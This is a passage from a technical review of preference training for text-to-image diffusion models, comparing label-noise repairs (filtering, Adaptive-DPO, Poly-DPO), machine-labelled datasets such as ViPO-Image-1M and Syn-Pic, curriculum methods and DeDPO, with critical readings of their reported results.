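Real labeling errors probably aren't random. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they should be more common when a pair is hard to judge. Language-model research suggests that the pattern of errors matters. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair and found plain DPO among the most sensitive methods. When *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in a way that favored shorter answers, Dr.DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. Success against random flips is therefore only weak evidence that a repair will work on Pick-a-Pic.

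### Pairs on which the measures disagree

Even sincere labels can cause problems when the preferred image is worse in some respects. Diffusion-DPO applies the same label at every time step, but different steps depend on different features of the image. Only the layout is visible at high noise, while fine details matter at low noise. If an image won because of its details despite a worse layout, the high-noise steps train the model toward the worse layout. The cat and dog pair has the opposite problem, since its low-noise steps train the model toward the fused leg.

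*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates that nearly half of the winners in Pick-a-Pic score lower than the loser on the aesthetic predictor, and about 40% score lower on CLIP. More than 70% score lower on at least one of the two. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored the version 2 pairs with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and CLIP. All five gave the same image the higher score in only 20.79% of pairs.

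These figures probably overstate the conflict. If winners' aesthetic and CLIP results were unrelated, 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of winners would be worse on at least one, about what the researchers found. The aesthetic predictor barely beats chance at predicting users' choices, so many of its disagreements may be mostly noise. Each added scorer also lowers the number of unanimous pairs. Five scorers choosing at random would all agree on 6.25% of pairs. The observed 20.79% is well above that, but it doesn't prove that the other 79% contain real trade-offs. Liang and colleagues say it is hard to quantify how often general and aesthetic preferences disagree, because building a validation set for aesthetics is difficult.

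Ranking the pairs by a single measure doesn't solve the problem. *BalancedDPO* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, after training on Pick-a-Pic images relabelled by HPS alone, beat the original model in 89.9% of comparisons scored by HPS but only 14.5% of those scored by the aesthetic predictor. With CLIP labels instead, the win rate was 63.3% when scored by the aesthetic predictor and 11.5% when scored by HPS.

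The method replaces the user's label with a majority vote among HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. The full method, which also replaces the reference model with the current model every 100 steps, beat the original model on all four measures, with win rates between 64% and 85%. When the researchers kept the reference model fixed, the voted labels gave lower win rates than ordinary Diffusion-DPO by HPS (63.0% against 70.7%) and PickScore (47.1% against 56.2%), and slightly higher ones by CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. The vote alone therefore did not clearly improve on the users' labels, even though the same four models were used to choose the labels and to score the results.

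### Filtering by score gaps

A more cautious approach keeps the user's label but drops the pair if other measures contradict it. Multi-Preference Consistent Filtering does this with three gaps, each equal to the winner's score minus the loser's:

- $G_A$ comes from the aesthetic predictor.
- $G_C$ comes from CLIP and measures the match between image and prompt.
- $G_V$ comes from VQAScore, another measure of that match.

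Version 1 of Pick-a-Pic has 511,840 pairs with a winner. The researchers tried three rules, all requiring the winner to score at least as well as the loser on both measures of prompt match. The rules differ in how far the winner's score from the aesthetic predictor may fall below the loser's.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Share | Aesthetic score after training | GenEval | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
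| No filter | 511,840 | 100% | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| $G_A \ge 0$, $G_C \ge 0$, $G_V \ge 0$ | 101,573 | 20% | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| $G_A \ge -0.5$, $G_C \ge 0$, $G_V \ge 0$ | 168,539 | 33% | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| $G_A \ge -1$, $G_C \ge 0$, $G_V \ge 0$ | 201,885 | 39% | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The scores on the right are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it wasn't trained directly on the filtered pairs. They were used to train a reward model built from parts of the diffusion model, which then ranked the generator's partly denoised samples. The filter was meant to address the time-step problem, which is that the reward model has to judge noisy images using labels that people gave to clean ones. A winner that is better in every respect is more likely to remain the better image under noise. Diffusion-DPO depends on a similar assumption, so the filter may help there too, but this experiment doesn't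 test that.

The strictest rule made the reward model's scores depend too little on the prompt, even though it should give the cleanest data. After that filter, the winner in every pair has an aesthetic score at least as high as the loser's, so visual appeal alone can predict the label. Prompt match predicts it equally well, but is harder for a network built from a diffusion model to learn because, unlike CLIP, the network was not explicitly trained to match images to text. The reward model therefore relied more on visual appeal. The correlation between its score gaps and the aesthetic predictor's rose from 0.13 without a filter to 0.49 with it, and the correlation with CLIP's fell from 0.23 to 0.10.

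Allowing the winner to look somewhat worse than the loser removes this shortcut, because aesthetics alone no longer identifies every winner. But too loose a threshold reverses the bias. At −1, the reward model slightly favored less attractive images (its correlation with the aesthetic predictor was −0.12). The researchers chose −0.5 because it gave the best balance.

That threshold came from trial and error, and another set of images would probably need a different one. The filter also discards two-thirds of the decided pairs. Some of these labels came from careless clicks, but in other cases the user may have seen something that CLIP and VQAScore missed.

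### Reweighting with Adaptive-DPO

Zhang and colleagues keep every pair and use the model being trained to decide how much weight each one gets. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, relies on the common finding that networks trained on noisy labels tend to learn the pattern shared by most examples before they memorize the exceptions. If a partly trained model still contradicts a label, the label may be an exception.

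The method compares the current model with running averages of its earlier weights, giving $M$ versions in all. For each pair, version $m$ has a margin $\ell_m$, which is positive if that version agrees with the label. The program then computes

$$d = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad v = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\ell_m - \bar{\ell}\right)^2, \qquad u = d \cdot v$$

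The first quantity, $d$, is high if the versions disagree with the label, and $v$ is high if their margins vary. The constant $\rho$ adjusts the scale. The paper calls $d$ and $v$ "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both come from versions of the model, not from annotators.

A high $u$ marks a likely minority label, and it changes the loss in two places:

$$L = -W \log \sigma(\beta \ell - \Gamma), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}, \qquad \Gamma = k_2 u^2 + b$$

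The weight $W$ reduces the influence of a suspicious pair. With $k_1 = 10$, the value for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with $u = 0.1$ counts half as much as one with $u = 0$. The term $\Gamma$ sets an extra margin that the model has to reach. Because $k_2$ is negative, this margin is larger for trusted pairs than for suspicious ones. Removing the margin term lowered ImageReward only from 0.43 to 0.41, so most of the improvement comes from the weight.

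Because $d$ is multiplied by $v$, $u$ would be zero if every version contradicted a label by exactly the same margin, since $v$ would then be zero. The pair would keep its full weight even though every version contradicted the label. Versions from different stages of training will rarely match so closely. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the share of flipped pairs rose with $u$, so $u$ can be used to find at least some of the errors.

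They then compared three losses on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are average ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts, where the untuned model scores −0.15:

| Labels flipped | Diffusion-DPO | Robust-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO trained with 30% of the labels flipped scored higher than Diffusion-DPO trained with none flipped. The flips still lowered Adaptive-DPO's score by 0.12 on these prompts, compared with 0.21 for Diffusion-DPO, and on the HPDv2 prompts both scores fell by 0.22. Adaptive-DPO already had much of its lead with the original labels.

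That lead is smaller on SDXL, where Adaptive-DPO scored 0.95 on the original labels, Robust-DPO 0.93 and Diffusion-DPO 0.87. Robust-DPO made small gains on both models in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they write that it brings no improvement on real data.

They also tried a simpler alternative: adding votes from PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and the aesthetic predictor to the user's label. Diffusion-DPO trained on the majority labels scored 0.32 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is good evidence for Adaptive-DPO, because the same four models scored the results, which should have helped a model trained on their votes. Adaptive-DPO was also slightly faster than voting, taking about 32 hours on eight V100 GPUs instead of 35. Plain Diffusion-DPO took 25 hours.

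The method depends on the exact form of the weight. Replacing $u$ with its square root cut the ImageReward score to 0.21, and a sigmoid-shaped weight cut it to 0.07, below plain Diffusion-DPO. All the scores come from reward models, with no human comparison of the final images. Ordinary SFT on the winners scored 0.31 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, nearly twice as much as Diffusion-DPO, yet Zhang and colleagues describe its images as low in quality.

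### Changing the loss with Poly-DPO

Li and colleagues change the loss itself and don't try to identify bad pairs. Their Poly-DPO adds one term to the DPO loss, with one adjustable number $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{Poly}} = -\log p + \alpha\,(1-p)$$

The name comes from writing $-\log p$ as an infinite sum of powers of $(1-p)$. The new term rescales the first of these powers, which changes the strength of the push on a pair from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens every push, but proportionally least for pairs whose labels have a very low probability under the model. The effect is clearest at a margin of 3 in either direction. The Robust-DPO column assumes a flip rate of 20%.

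| | DPO | Robust-DPO | Poly-DPO, $\alpha = 8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model agrees with the label ($p = 0.953$) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Model is undecided ($p = 0.5$) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| Model rejects the label ($p = 0.047$) | 0.95 | 1.29 | 1.31 |

DPO gives rejected labels twenty times the weight of accepted ones. Robust-DPO and Poly-DPO reduce that ratio to between 3 and 4. Poly-DPO gives the most weight to undecided pairs, while DPO and Robust-DPO give the most to rejected labels.

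The new term is also useful because random label flips don't change the direction of its average push. A flip changes the term from $1-p$ to $p$, and since the two add up to one, flips at a rate $f$ only multiply the average push by $1-2f$. But the term ignores how strong a preference is, and always pushes the model toward certainty in the more common choice. In the earlier example, where flips had reduced a 90% preference to 74%, plain DPO would settle at 74% and Poly-DPO with $\alpha = 8$ at about 94%, above the true rate.

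Li and colleagues tried ten values of Poly-DPO's parameter, from −1 to 10, on version 2 of Pick-a-Pic, and 8 worked best. With that value, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 49.9 on GenEval, compared with 43.0 with Diffusion-DPO and 42.3 untuned. SDXL scored 60.3, compared with 58.0 with Diffusion-DPO and 55.6 untuned. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score rose from 0.09 untuned to 0.30 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.68 with Poly-DPO.

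The GenEval result is more convincing than the reward scores because GenEval doesn't use a preference model. The team chose $\alpha$ using 1,200 prompts, some of them from the test sets used for the reward scores, which may have inflated those scores. The Diffusion-DPO figures also come from the officially released weights, not a matched training run. Diffusion-KTO, a method that trains on single images marked good or bad, nearly equalled Poly-DPO on ImageReward (0.63) but scored only 43.7 on GenEval. Poly-DPO's gain therefore seems to include real progress on counting, colours and similar details, at least on the older and weaker model.

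### Rebuilding the data: ViPO-Image-1M

Li and colleagues also built ViPO-Image-1M, a dataset of one million pairs at 1,024 pixels, with 200,000 in each of five categories. Each pair's label covers only one quality, which should keep it from mixing layout, beauty and prompt match. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, made most of the judgments.

- **Prompt match.** A vision-language model changed one to three details in a caption, such as the season, a pose or the number of objects. The generator Seedream-3.0 made one image from each caption, and the image from the original caption won by rule.
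- **Text rendering.** A text-recognition program compared two images with the wording in the prompt. If both were right or both were wrong, the model Seed-VL-1.5 chose.
- **People.** The team took 80,000 existing images, some selected because they showed anatomical flaws, and generated 120,000 more. Seedream-3.0 made a rival for each, and Seed-VL-1.5 picked the more accurate human figure.
- **Composition.** Seedream-3.0 competed with Qwen-Image, HiDream or Midjourney, and three vision-language models voted.
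- **Aesthetics.** The same three models voted between an existing synthetic image and a new one from Seedream-3.0.

In the last three categories, every pair contains an image from Seedream-3.0 and one from another source. If the judges usually preferred the Seedream-3.0 image, these 600,000 pairs mainly teach a model to imitate Seedream-3.0. Li and colleagues don't report how often it won. Seedream-3.0 and Seed-VL-1.5 also both come from ByteDance, where most of the paper's researchers work, so the judge may favor the kind of picture the generator makes.

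A small human study tentatively supports the machine labels. Eighteen people judged 40 image pairs per category, and the labels matched the majority's choice in 84.0% of them. Li and colleagues say this is better than the average person, who agreed with the majority 74.9% of the time on images. But elsewhere they put the average rater's agreement at 87.2% across images and videos, which would make the machine labels a little less reliable than a typical person. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judging models' biases may have entered the dataset, and that they did not compare the labels with human ones on a large scale. *DeDPO* (2026) addresses this weakness by combining machine labels with a small human-labelled set.

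On ViPO-Image-1M, the changed loss no longer helps. Values of $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 made no significant difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, so Li and colleagues used zero throughout. At zero the extra term vanishes, so their "Poly-DPO" results for this dataset are ordinary Diffusion-DPO results. They take the lack of difference as confirmation that the labels are clean, and suggest using the best $\alpha$ to test any dataset, with a large positive value indicating conflicting labels and a negative value indicating pairs that are too easy.

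The evidence for that test is weaker than it seems. Training on Pick-a-Pic started from the untuned model, while training on ViPO-Image-1M started from a model already tuned with SFT on the winners. The images and labels also differed between the two datasets, so any of these three differences could have changed the best $\alpha$.

The dataset itself clearly works. These are the GenEval scores:

| Model | Untuned | After SFT on the winners | After SFT and Diffusion-DPO |
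| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

For the two newer models, more than half of the gain came from SFT, which trains only on the winners. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT raised ImageReward to 0.84, while preference training without SFT raised it to only 0.64. A good part of ViPO's advantage over Pick-a-Pic must therefore come from better winners rather than cleaner labels. The losers did matter for text rendering. SFT cut FLUX.1-dev's word accuracy from 0.49 to 0.21, and preference training then raised it to 0.69.

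Licensing may prevent the release of the Seedream-3.0 images, so the team made a public version with FLUX.2-dev images instead and new labels from three vision-language models. Models trained on the public version had GenEval scores equal to or up to 0.03 lower than those trained on the original. Text rendering declined more, and FLUX.1-dev reached a word accuracy of only 0.51, barely above its untuned score.

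### Does down-weighting remove errors or tastes?

It almost certainly removes some of both. Adaptive-DPO and Poly-DPO reduce the relative influence of labels that contradict what the model has learned from the other pairs. The filter drops labels that contradict CLIP, VQAScore or, by a wide enough margin, the aesthetic predictor. None of these signals shows why the user made the choice.

The experiments with flipped labels can't show whether the method discounts only mistakes or unusual tastes too, because every flip is an error by construction. Zhang and colleagues group both together as "minority samples" and want the model to follow the general public. If their method works as intended, it reduces the weight of the cat-girl label, although 7 of the 25 people they asked agreed with it. The improved scores don't settle the question either, because reward models fitted to many people's pooled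 choices mostly reflect common preferences. A generator can therefore score higher by losing a minority taste as well as by ignoring mistakes.

Poly-DPO can marginalize a large minority even when no labels are wrong. If people split 60 to 40 over a type of pair, plain DPO fits a probability of 60% for the more popular choice. Poly-DPO with $\alpha = 8$ fits about 83%, so the generator moves toward the majority's taste as if only about 17% of people disagreed.

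Down-weighting may be acceptable for a general-purpose generator, because a single implicit reward could never fully serve both groups and careless labels harm training. But it discards information that a generator needs if it is to adapt to each user.

A researcher could use Pick-a-Pic's user records to test directly whether the labels that Adaptive-DPO treats as least reliable are mistakes or personal tastes. If they are tastes, the same user's other choices should predict them better than everyone's pooled choices do. Bai and colleagues found such an advantage for users' choices in general, so many of these labels may reflect taste.

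## Syn-Pic: pairs ranked by reward models

A reward model gives the same image the same score every time, so none of its labels come from careless clicks, but it tends to repeat its mistakes across similar pairs. Karthik and colleagues accepted this tradeoff in 2024 when they built Syn-Pic, a dataset labeled entirely by reward models, and RankDPO, a version of Diffusion-DPO that trains on it.

### From five sets of scores to one ranking

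Syn-Pic reuses about 58,000 prompts from version 2 of Pick-a-Pic and generates new images for them. Four generators (SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Cascade) each make one image per prompt, 232,000 in all. Five scorers then rate every image. Four of them, HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), PickScore, ImageReward and MPS, are models of human preference. The fifth, VQAScore, measures only how well the image matches the prompt.

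The scorers use different scales, so the program doesn't average their scores. It counts wins. Each image meets three rivals under each of five scorers, which makes 15 comparisons, and its pooled score is the share that it wins:

$$\phi(x^i) = \frac{C_i}{n(k-1)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of wins, $n$ the number of scorers and $k$ the number of images. The table shows how each scorer ranks the images in an invented example.

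| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| MPS | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| PickScore | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| VQAScore | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| ImageReward | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| Wins out of 15 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Pooled score | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

First place earns three wins, second place two and third place one. Image A wins 12 comparisons and scores 0.8.

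Counting wins avoids the problem of scales, but a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. Even if image C were the only image that contained everything in the prompt, and VQAScore rated it far above the rest, it would still finish one comparison behind B. Karthik and colleagues call the pooled score the probability that an image is preferred, but this is true only if "preferred" means scored higher by the five models.

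RankDPO applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to every pair in the ranking and weights each pair. The weight is the difference between the two images' gains, $2^{\phi}-1$, multiplied by the difference between their values of $1/\log(1+\text{rank})$. Both factors are large when one image is near the top and the other near the bottom. In the example, the pair A and D weighs about 39 times as much as the pair B and C, and the three pairs that include A make up 88% of the total weight. Ranking the wrong image first therefore affects most of the training signal, while misordering mediocre images does little harm. On SDXL, the weighting improves prompt following only slightly, from 78.84 for plain DPO with the same labels to 79.15 for DPO weighted by gains alone and 79.26 for the full ranking loss.

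*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (2026) builds ranked lists from human feedback rather than machine labels and reports better results than DPO on separate pairs.

### What the $200 buys

Karthik and colleagues estimate that Syn-Pic cost about $200, including less than $20 for labelling. They estimate nearly $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic, assuming 5 cents for each choice. Generating and labelling the Syn-Pic images took 10 days on one A100 GPU, or the equivalent spread over several. That is 240 hours, so the $200 figure implies a rate of about 85 cents an hour. At three times that rate, the total would still be only about $600.

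The price doesn't include the human labour behind the scorers. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from well over a million human judgments between them, and Syn-Pic uses that work for free because the teams released their models. Relying on these scorers also weakens the claim that synthetic data keeps datasets from going out of date. A developer can replace the images whenever a better generator appears, but PickScore learned from images made in 2022 and 2023. Running it on newer images doesn't teach it which of their subtler faults bother people, so someone will eventually have to collect new human choices.

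Training is cheaper as well. RankDPO took about 6 GPU-days on SDXL, compared with 30 for Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic.

### The same model with different labels

The paper's most useful experiment trains SDXL with several kinds of labels. DSG is the usual DPG-Bench score for prompt following, and Q-Align, a vision-language model, rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

| Training of SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
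| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic version 2 | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |

The runs with random labels, HPSv2.1 labels and labels pooled from five scorers are meant to differ only in their labels, so comparing them shows the labels' effect. Replacing random labels with pooled ones raises DSG by 3.18 points, about three-quarters of the total gain over untrained SDXL, so the scorers' rankings contain information that SDXL can use.

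The table gives 78.84 for reward-model labels and 76.74 for human labels, but the labels may not explain the difference, because the Pick-a-Pic run also used different images. Pick-a-Pic's images are smaller and come from older generators, and it has more pairs. The Pick-a-Pic scores are also identical to those the paper gives for Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO model, so the training set-up probably differed too.

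Karthik and colleagues credit the quality of the images, and another of their results supports this. SFT on Syn-Pic's winners alone reached a DSG score of 76.56 and a Q-Align score of 0.78, nearly matching Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic for prompt following and beating it for visual quality. But the reward models chose those winners, so this result doesn't separate the effect of image quality from the effect of selection.

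The loss also matters. MaPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, scored 0.80 on Q-Align after training SDXL on a million images. Diffusion-DPO scored only 0.74 after training on what appear to be the same Pick-a-Pic images, so the age of those images can't fully explain its low score.

Training on Syn-Pic's images with human labels, and separately on Pick-a-Pic's images relabeled by the five scorers, would separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. *BalancedDPO* reports a test similar to the second run, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the reference model stayed fixed, labels from a vote among four scorers did not clearly improve on the users' labels. This fits with newer images explaining much of Syn-Pic's advantage, but the base model and the scorers were different.

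### Why random labels shouldn't help

The one-point gain from random labels is odd. One might guess that SDXL benefits just from seeing images by newer generators, as it would under SFT. DPO doesn't work like that. With random labels, a beautiful image is the loser as often as it is the winner, so the loss pushes the model away from it as often as toward it. If $m$ is the margin for one order of the images, the average loss over both orders is

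$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, where training starts, so random labels don't move the model on average.

The gain could be due to chance, since the table gives one score per run, with no error bars, and random labels moved VQAScore by only 0.09. The pushes also may not cancel exactly in a finite dataset, or some side effect of training may help with long prompts. Repeating the run with several sets of random labels would settle this. An average of about 74.65 across those runs would mean the gain was noise.

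Either way, a difference of about one point in DSG is weak evidence about labels, and several of the paper's comparisons show differences no larger than that. Pick-a-Pic's labels beat random ones by 1.08 points. VQAScore offers some support, with Pick-a-Pic ahead by 1.25, but the two runs are tied at 0.74 on visual quality. Pooling five scorers beats using HPSv2.1 alone by 0.80 points, but VQAScore is practically unchanged and Q-Align is slightly lower. The conclusion that pooling beats the best single scorer therefore rests on one small difference in DSG.

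### One generator or four

Because Syn-Pic mixes images from different generators, SDXL might also simply be learning to copy a stronger model. SD3-Medium, which scores 85.54 on DSG without tuning, follows prompts much better than SDXL, so its images should often win.

The comparison set that Karthik and colleagues sampled from SDXL alone tests this. Both of these runs used the RankDPO loss.

| Images in the training pairs | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
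| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
| Four generators | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

Training on SDXL's own images accounted for about four-fifths of the DSG gain, so most of the improvement in prompt following doesn't depend on copying another model. SDXL can already produce images that match the prompt well, and training on the labels makes it do so more often. Using the model's own images is therefore useful to anyone who lacks access to a better generator or isn't allowed to train on its output.

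With SDXL's images alone, however, the Q-Align score for visual quality rose only to 0.74, no higher than with random labels. This is probably because SDXL's images for a given prompt have much the same style. A ranking can pick out differences such as whether the second umbrella is there or the sign is spelled correctly, but the model can't learn from it a style that none of the images have.

The source of the better look is less clear. SD3-Medium is an unlikely one, since it scores only 0.67 on Q-Align, below SDXL. PixArt-Sigma and Stable Cascade seem more plausible. Training SD3-Medium itself on Syn-Pic raised its Q-Align score only to 0.68, although its GenEval score rose from 0.70 to 0.74. It had already been trained with DPO on three million human preferences, which may have left less to gain. The effect of these images on visual quality evidently depends on the model being trained.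 The later discussion of distribution shift covers how far the images lie from that model's own output.

### VQAScore as labeller and judge

VQAScore was one of the five scorers that ranked the training images, and it was also the metric for evaluating the trained models. This is the circularity described earlier, but it seems to matter little here. The model trained on labels from all five scorers scored 86.27, while the model trained on labels from HPSv2.1 alone scored 86.22. If using VQAScore for labelling had inflated the scores much, the gap should be wider.

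DSG isn't a fully independent check, because it also relies on a vision-language model to judge whether an image fits its prompt. GenEval is more independent because it uses object detectors. After RankDPO on the full dataset, SDXL's GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Its score on prompts with two objects rose from 0.74 to 0.86, but its score on prompts about position fell from 0.15 to 0.14. Either the reward models gave little weight to where objects were, or SDXL seldom produced a correct arrangement for them to reward.

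The human study is the strongest evidence that the whole pipeline works. People chose the better overall image for each of 450 DPG-Bench prompts, judging both prompt match and visual quality. They preferred RankDPO's images to those from plain SDXL and from SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic. Human raters played no part in labelling Syn-Pic, so this result can't come from using the same scorer to label the training pairs and judge the outputs. But the study compares complete recipes, each with its own images, labels and loss, so it doesn't show whether five scorers are better than one or how human labels on the same images would have performed.

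### Choosing pairs by score gap

RankDPO uses all six pairs from each list of four images. Hundreds of images per prompt would produce far more pairs, so a developer would have to decide which ones to show the model and when.

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru et al., 2024) introduces Curriculum-DPO, which trains first on the pairs whose scores differ most. The method scores the images for a prompt with one reward model and sorts the pairs by the gap between their scores. If four images score 6.5, 6.1, 5.6 and 5.5, training begins with the first and last images, whose gap is 1.0, and gradually adds pairs with smaller gaps. The method also sets a minimum gap, and a minimum of 0.2 would exclude the pair at 5.6 and 5.5.

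Wide gaps in rank should reflect obvious differences, such as a missing animal, and narrow ones should reflect details. Randomly drawn pairs mostly have narrow gaps. A set of 500 ranked images contains 124,750 pairs, of which only 4% are at least 400 places apart, while 36% are fewer than 100 apart. Without a curriculum, the model would train on few obvious cases early on.

In the experiments, the curriculum has five stages. The first four take 400 training steps each, and the fifth, which draws on all the eligible pairs, takes the remaining 8,400. Croitoru and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on a Latent Consistency Model (LCM), a faster generator derived from it. For two of their three datasets, the model being trained had generated the images before training began.

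Curriculum-DPO beat plain DPO on every measure. On a set of prompts about animals, Stable Diffusion 1.5's HPSv2 score rose from 0.278 to 0.283 with DPO and 0.286 with the curriculum. LCM's score rose from 0.291 to 0.299 with DPO and 0.324 with the curriculum. The same reward models ranked the pairs, so we can't tell from these scores whether people like the result.

Nine people rated images from 1 to 5, and their ratings are more informative than the automatic scores. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training on the aesthetic predictor's rankings, except for the DDPO row, where reinforcement learning optimized the predictor's score directly.

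| | Aesthetic predictor | Human rating of aesthetics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 5.52 | 3.51 |
| DDPO | 5.82 | 3.45 |
| DPO | 5.71 | 2.91 |
| Curriculum-DPO | 5.82 | 3.66 |

Plain DPO raised the aesthetic predictor's score but made the images look worse to people. DDPO and Curriculum-DPO tied on the predictor's score, but people rated Curriculum-DPO's images higher. The study was small, the images were only 256 pixels on a side, and the aesthetic predictor is a particularly crude scorer. Still, the results are direct evidence that DPO on machine-ranked pairs can pass a reward model's faults on to a generator, even without reinforcement learning.

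The method's successor, *Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026), keeps the ordering and mostly changes the model rather than the pairs. It gradually enlarges the part of the network that training can alter, so that a large network doesn't overfit to the easy pairs at the start. Training updates the generator through small added matrices, which the method enlarges and adds to more layers as the gaps narrow. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from the DrawBench benchmark, enlarging the matrices alone raised the aesthetic predictor's score from 5.71 to 5.74, adding them to more layers alone raised it to 5.80, and doing both raised it to 5.88.

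Some of the improvement over Curriculum-DPO, the older method, may come from a change in learning rate. The 2024 and 2026 papers report the same scores for Curriculum-DPO but different learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.00005. If those scores come from the 2024 setting, the two methods were compared at different learning rates.

Croitoru and colleagues also offer a version that needs no reward model. It makes the losers by blanking out part of the prompt's numerical representation, starting with 90% and ending with 10%, so the losers become gradually harder to tell from the winners. On the animal prompts, this version raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's text-alignment score from 0.680 to 0.747, while the version with a reward model reached 0.774.

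### Can pooling remove the bias?

Requiring a minimum gap in reward score removes many wrong labels, but it doesn't make the remaining pairs less biased. Croitoru and colleagues are therefore only partly right to suggest that it keeps the generator from overfitting to the reward model's biases.

In the earlier example of a scorer that also rewards saturated colours, suppose that quality and saturation vary independently and are normally distributed, and that quality accounts for three-quarters of the variance in score gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 2, then in a pair with a gap of 1, quality contributes 0.75 on average and saturation 0.25, and the label is wrong about 19% of the time. In a pair with a gap of 4, the label is almost never wrong, but the average contributions rise to 3 and 1, so the winner's average lead in saturation is also four times as large. The generator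 therefore still learns to favour quality and saturation in the same proportions, from pairs that differ more in both.

Pooling is meant to reduce the bias directly, and Karthik and colleagues give this as a reason for using five scorers. They expect it to reduce over-optimization, in which the scores go up but the images don't improve. If one scorer gives higher scores to saturated colours and the others don't, the others can outweigh it. Using fixed pairs also gives some protection, because training can't reward the generator for new images that the scorers overrate, as it could if the ranking were repeated during training.

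How much pooling helps depends on how independent the scorers are. Suppose each of the five has its own bias and all share another of the same size. Averaging cuts the variance from the separate biases to a fifth but doesn't reduce the variance from the shared one, so the total falls by 40%, rather than the 80% expected if all the biases were independent. Syn-Pic's scorers have a good deal in common, since PickScore, HPSv2.1 and VQAScore all use CLIP networks and four of the five are models of human preference. Scorers with different origins can also share weaknesses. HPS and ImageReward both missed many of the visible defects in Hong and colleagues' test, so counting their wins won't reliably catch a defect such as a duplicated limb.

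The table of labels is inconclusive. Going from HPSv2.1 alone to five scorers raised prompt following slightly and lowered Q-Align from 0.83 to 0.81. This would be consistent with HPSv2.1 being biased toward polished images and the other scorers reducing that bias, but the differences could also be due to chance, and nobody asked people to compare the two models.

Voting among the scorers does less to prevent sameness of style. If most of them favor the look of one generator's images, that generator will supply most of the winners, and the model in training will drift toward that look regardless of the prompt. DSG, VQAScore, Q-Align and GenEval all grade one image at a time, so none of them would detect that images for different prompts were becoming more alike. The share of first places won by each of the four generators would be a useful warning and is easy to compute.

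Pooling is still worth doing, since running all five scorers adds less than $20 to the cost, but it doesn't replace checking the ranking against people's choices. At 5 cents a choice, 2,000 human comparisons of Syn-Pic's images would cost $100, half the price of the dataset. They would show how often the pooled ranking differs from human choices and whether the differences tend toward a particular look.

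## DeDPO: combining few human labels with many machine labels

Developers can use a few thousand human comparisons to check a machine's rankings and also to correct its errors during training. *DeDPO*, a February 2026 paper by Khiem Pham and colleagues, considers a developer who has thousands of image pairs but can afford human labels for only some of them. A cheap labeller ranks the rest and makes mistakes of unknown kinds.

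The researchers ruled out reward models such as PickScore as labellers because these are trained on the kind of large human-labelled dataset that the developer lacks. They instead tried CLIP, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the image generator's own implicit reward.

Qwen's mistakes followed a pattern. It tended to rank the image in the requested art style higher, while users often chose the one that looked more like a photograph, even when the prompt asked for a painting. Losses built for random label errors can't correct this, because they contain no information about the direction of the labeller's bias.

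### How the bias gets into the model

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each pair has one image in the requested painting style and one that looks like a photograph. The machine labels every pair, and people label a random 250.

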